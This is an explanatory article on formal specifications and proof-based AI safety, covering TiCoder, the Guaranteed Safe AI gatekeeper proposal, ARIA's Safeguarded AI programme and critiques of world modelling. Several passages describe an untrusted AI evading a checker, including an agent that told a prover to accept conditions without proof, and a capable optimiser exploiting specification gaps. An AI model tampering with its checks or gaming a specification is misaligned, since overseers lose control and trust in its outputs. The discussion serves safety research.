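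Examples can still miss many errors in a contract. Of the contracts in *VerusEval* that passed every available example, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to their references. The researchers also deliberately altered 943 contracts, and the examples exposed 771 of the changes. One change the examples missed was the deletion of the requirement *N* > 0. Every invalid input in the collection also broke another requirement, so the altered contract still rejected them all. An input that broke only *N* > 0 would have exposed the deletion. Mutation testing, which makes deliberate changes like these, can reveal where such an example is missing. Developers also use it on human-written specifications.

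### Asking people to decide

Sometimes only the user can say what the correct output for an example is, because verification cannot determine what the user meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean returning 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could mean returning 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely.

The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different results. It then shows the user a possible result, and the user says whether it is right. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no rules out every candidate that keeps duplicates, without reading any code or logic. The approved examples can be reused as tests after later changes.

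Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the sample was small and the tasks were short benchmark problems. The method also depends on the code candidates disagreeing. If the model misreads the request the same way every time, there is no disagreement to ask the developer about. An unstated need, such as keeping data through a power cut, could be missed for the same reason.

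GitHub's PDD Kit, a prototype, has the team sign off on the intent before any proof begins. This leaves the decision to people who know what the software is for, while the intent is still easy to change. But approval of a document is not strong evidence that it is right. The SHOLIS proofs exposed 50 faults in a specification that two teams had already reviewed. A team would probably notice more if it had to approve particular results, such as 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, as well as the general rule. An agent may also introduce a mistake when it translates the approved intent into logic, so the team should run the same examples against the formal version.

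## Proposals to rest AI safety on formal specifications

A function's specification covers what one program does. Some AI safety researchers want specifications that also cover what happens in the world when an AI acts, so that people could use a very capable AI without having to trust it.

### A checker between the AI and the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

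- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

Suppose an AI plans how a town's battery charges and discharges. The battery holds up to 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) and also backs up the hospital, so the safety specification requires it to keep at least 2 MWh at all times. According to the world model, the town will draw between 1 and 1.5 MWh in each of the four hours of the evening peak. The AI proposes to start the peak with 7 MWh. The verifier has to allow for the highest demand in every hour, which would leave:

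7 − 4 × 1.5 = 1 MWh

The verifier rejects the plan, even though average demand would leave exactly 2 MWh. A plan that starts with 8 MWh passes.

Only a plan that passes verification reaches the battery's controller. The verifier rejects a failing plan whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to cut off the hospital, so the operators don't need to know how the AI works or what it is aiming at. They do have to trust the verifier, the demand figures and the 2 MWh requirement, and make sure the AI has no other way to act. If it can send messages to the engineers, the proof doesn't cover what it might persuade them to do.

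Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. A level 7 specification would capture everything people might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write one. Handwritten rules for limited properties, like the battery's reserve, are at level 3. Amazon's engineers use partial specifications of this kind.

### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. Under their proposal, powerful programs would come with proofs that they meet their specifications, and hardware would not run a program without a valid proof.

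Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. Data centres would not run uncertified AI, DNA synthesisers would not make the sequence, and drones would not take off to disperse it. AI could write the programs and proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. People would remain in charge of the specifications, and AI would help them find missing requirements.

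For hardware to block every unproved program, there would have to be a global standard covering every maker of powerful chips.

Their argument that proof is the only path to safe AI starts from a theorem of logic: if a statement is true of everything that fits a formal description, it can be proved from that description. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is a good reason to worry about systems without proofs. But a property may have a proof that nobody has found yet, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. A proof also rules out only the violations that the description can represent. For example, WPA2 had a proof, but the attack on it used a step that the proof's model left out.

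Tegmark and Omohundro expect the verified programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted a network's method for adding numbers as Python code, and Dafny was then used to prove the code correct for all numbers. But most of what people want from AGI lacks the perfect specification that addition has.

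### What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has done

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a checker like the one for the battery. ARIA has since changed most of the plan:

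| Part | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded to cover software, hardware and more |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | Mainly cybersecurity |

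In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple no longer thought a dedicated team to develop the AI side was worth the money, because ordinary models would probably gain many of the same abilities soon anyway.

The reason for changing the applications matters more for AI safety. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than general-purpose chat, because it hypothesised that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress has disproved this. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A gatekeeper can still protect a power grid that uses one, but it can't restrain an AI that people can also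 run without a gatekeeper.

The results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of them as closed and at least eleven as active. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received first-stage funding for applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper in operation in any of the original fields, and it cancelled the second stage of the applications work.

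In May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of these teams and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack their software. By early December, ARIA had not announced the winners. As evidence that this can work, Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

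Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because what must be modeled is mostly software, which is much easier to model than a patient or an economy. For the same reason, success there would be only weak evidence about the harder cases. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to build verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

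### Can people model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This checked for bugs in the code but did not verify the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

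The DNA example is harder still. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating the whole human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of a real body to start from.

A commenter on the post objects that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs no model of the body. This seems right, and such a machine would be useful. But it could still make a new pathogen that is not on the list, and people fear that a capable AI might design one.

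In reply to Dickson, Omohundro mainly argues that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Omohundro adds that the laws of physics behind everyday life are completely known. Other commenters doubt that this helps much. One argues that someone who knew only those laws, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict how it freezes under pressure. Engineers fill such gaps with measurements, so their models are reliable only under conditions like those they have measured.

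Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models will be imperfect and suggest several ways to allow for it. One is a conservative model, which covers a range of possibilities, as the battery's model does with demand. It can also allow people any behaviour within a stated set. A model of TCAS that let pilots disobey could have exposed the flaw in the reversal rule. But a more conservative model also makes the verifier reject more plans that would be useful. If demand could reach 3 MWh an hour, the battery would need 14 MWh at the start of the peak, more than it can hold, so no plan would pass.

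Another is to put a number on the doubt. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If the error probability is 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability of no error is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Proofs therefore give much stronger guarantees over short periods, and operators can require the AI to pass the check again before each new period.

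They can also monitor the system while it runs. If the town draws 1.6 MWh in an hour, the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller can reserve the remaining charge for the hospital. This works only if the monitor measures the right thing and the backup has time to act, so it would be of little use after someone had released a virus.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but writing it down doesn't make it accurate. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But causing harm often takes less knowledge than ruling it out. For example, an arsonist can reliably start a fire without being able to predict where it will spread.

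Even if the model is accurate, users need to know that it describes the machine they are using. Dickson notes that a buyer can't easily confirm that a DNA synthesiser has the same circuits as the one in the proof, and a chatbot's user can't inspect the computer at the other end of the connection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but somebody would still have to check that the factory built it correctly.

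Progress since 2024 has not settled this dispute. AI has become far better at proofs, as Anthropic's work on open-source libraries shows, but Dickson already expected AI to help with proofs. His doubts were about modelling and specification, where there is much less evidence of progress.

### Can people specify "harm"?

A company might want a proof that its chatbot never gives harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree in some cases about whether anyone has been harmed. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context, so a rule that allows only true material would not be enough to prevent misinformation.

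One commenter on Dickson's post explains why this is hard even for software. A developer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions using only the program and its specification. Proving that the program's ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server is much harder, because it requires a description of every other system the program might affect.

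Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit in its title. But a gatekeeper can reject some safe programs and still be useful, provided that it accepts enough of them. The battery's verifier, for example, rejected a plan that would probably have worked.

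The proponents' main answer is to define safety separately for each use. A battery's reserve and a minimum distance between vehicles are much easier to define than harm in general. A specification can also limit the probability of a bad outcome compared with doing nothing. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and the people affected may disagree about it. Ammann lists combining their preferences fairly as an unsolved problem.

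### An untrusted builder and a faulty specification

"Alignment" can refer to two risks here. The AI that produces the program or plan (the builder) may pursue something other than the specification, or the specification may fail to capture what people want, even if the builder follows it exactly.

A sound checker limits what an untrustworthy builder can do, but only for the properties it checks. If the world model is right, an AI trying to leave the hospital without power could not get a plan that drains the reserve past the checker. It could still ruin the battery by charging it too fast if the specification has no rule against that. It could also try to interfere with the check, as Philipp's agent did when it told the prover to accept conditions without proof. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore don't let the AI write the proof checker.

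A checker cannot enforce a requirement that people forgot to specify. Suppose the operators also let the AI disconnect individual streets, and ask for the cheapest plan that keeps the hospital's reserve. The AI may save money by cutting off a street every evening, and the plan will pass. The AI has no hidden aim and has done what the operators asked, like the agent that made a database faster by no longer keeping the data.

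A more capable builder can make this worse because it searches more of the possible solutions. Suppose one in a million of the plans that pass exploits a gap in the specification, and these plans cost less to carry out than any the operators would want. An AI that compares 1,000 random passing plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. With the same specification, an AI that compares 10 million is almost certain to find one and will choose it because it costs less.

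Errors in the world model create the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that a learned world model is safe to use. If a model underestimates the danger of a few unusual plans, an AI looking for the plan that scores best may choose one of them because of the error. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would then be far too low for the plans the AI selects, and the calculated guarantee would be too high.

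Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that a specification may need to be very accurate when the AI is good at planning. They also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. The operators could ask for any plan under £1,000 instead of the cheapest one, but the first one the AI finds could still cut off a street. The optimiser in ACAS X also works to costs that people set, but its designers could look for odd advice in simulations and change the costs before any aircraft used the system. People can do the same with an AI's plans if there are few enough to examine and the mistakes are easy to recognise.

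A capable AI can also help improve the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a draft or find cases where two drafts give different results. It might show the operators one plan that disconnects a street and one that doesn't, and ask which they prefer. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is funding tools to help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

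But this help requires some of the trust in the AI that the checker was meant to make unnecessary. An AI that favoured the cheaper plan could leave the street unmentioned, and no proof would reveal the omission. Ammann writes that how much AI can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. Ammann also lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
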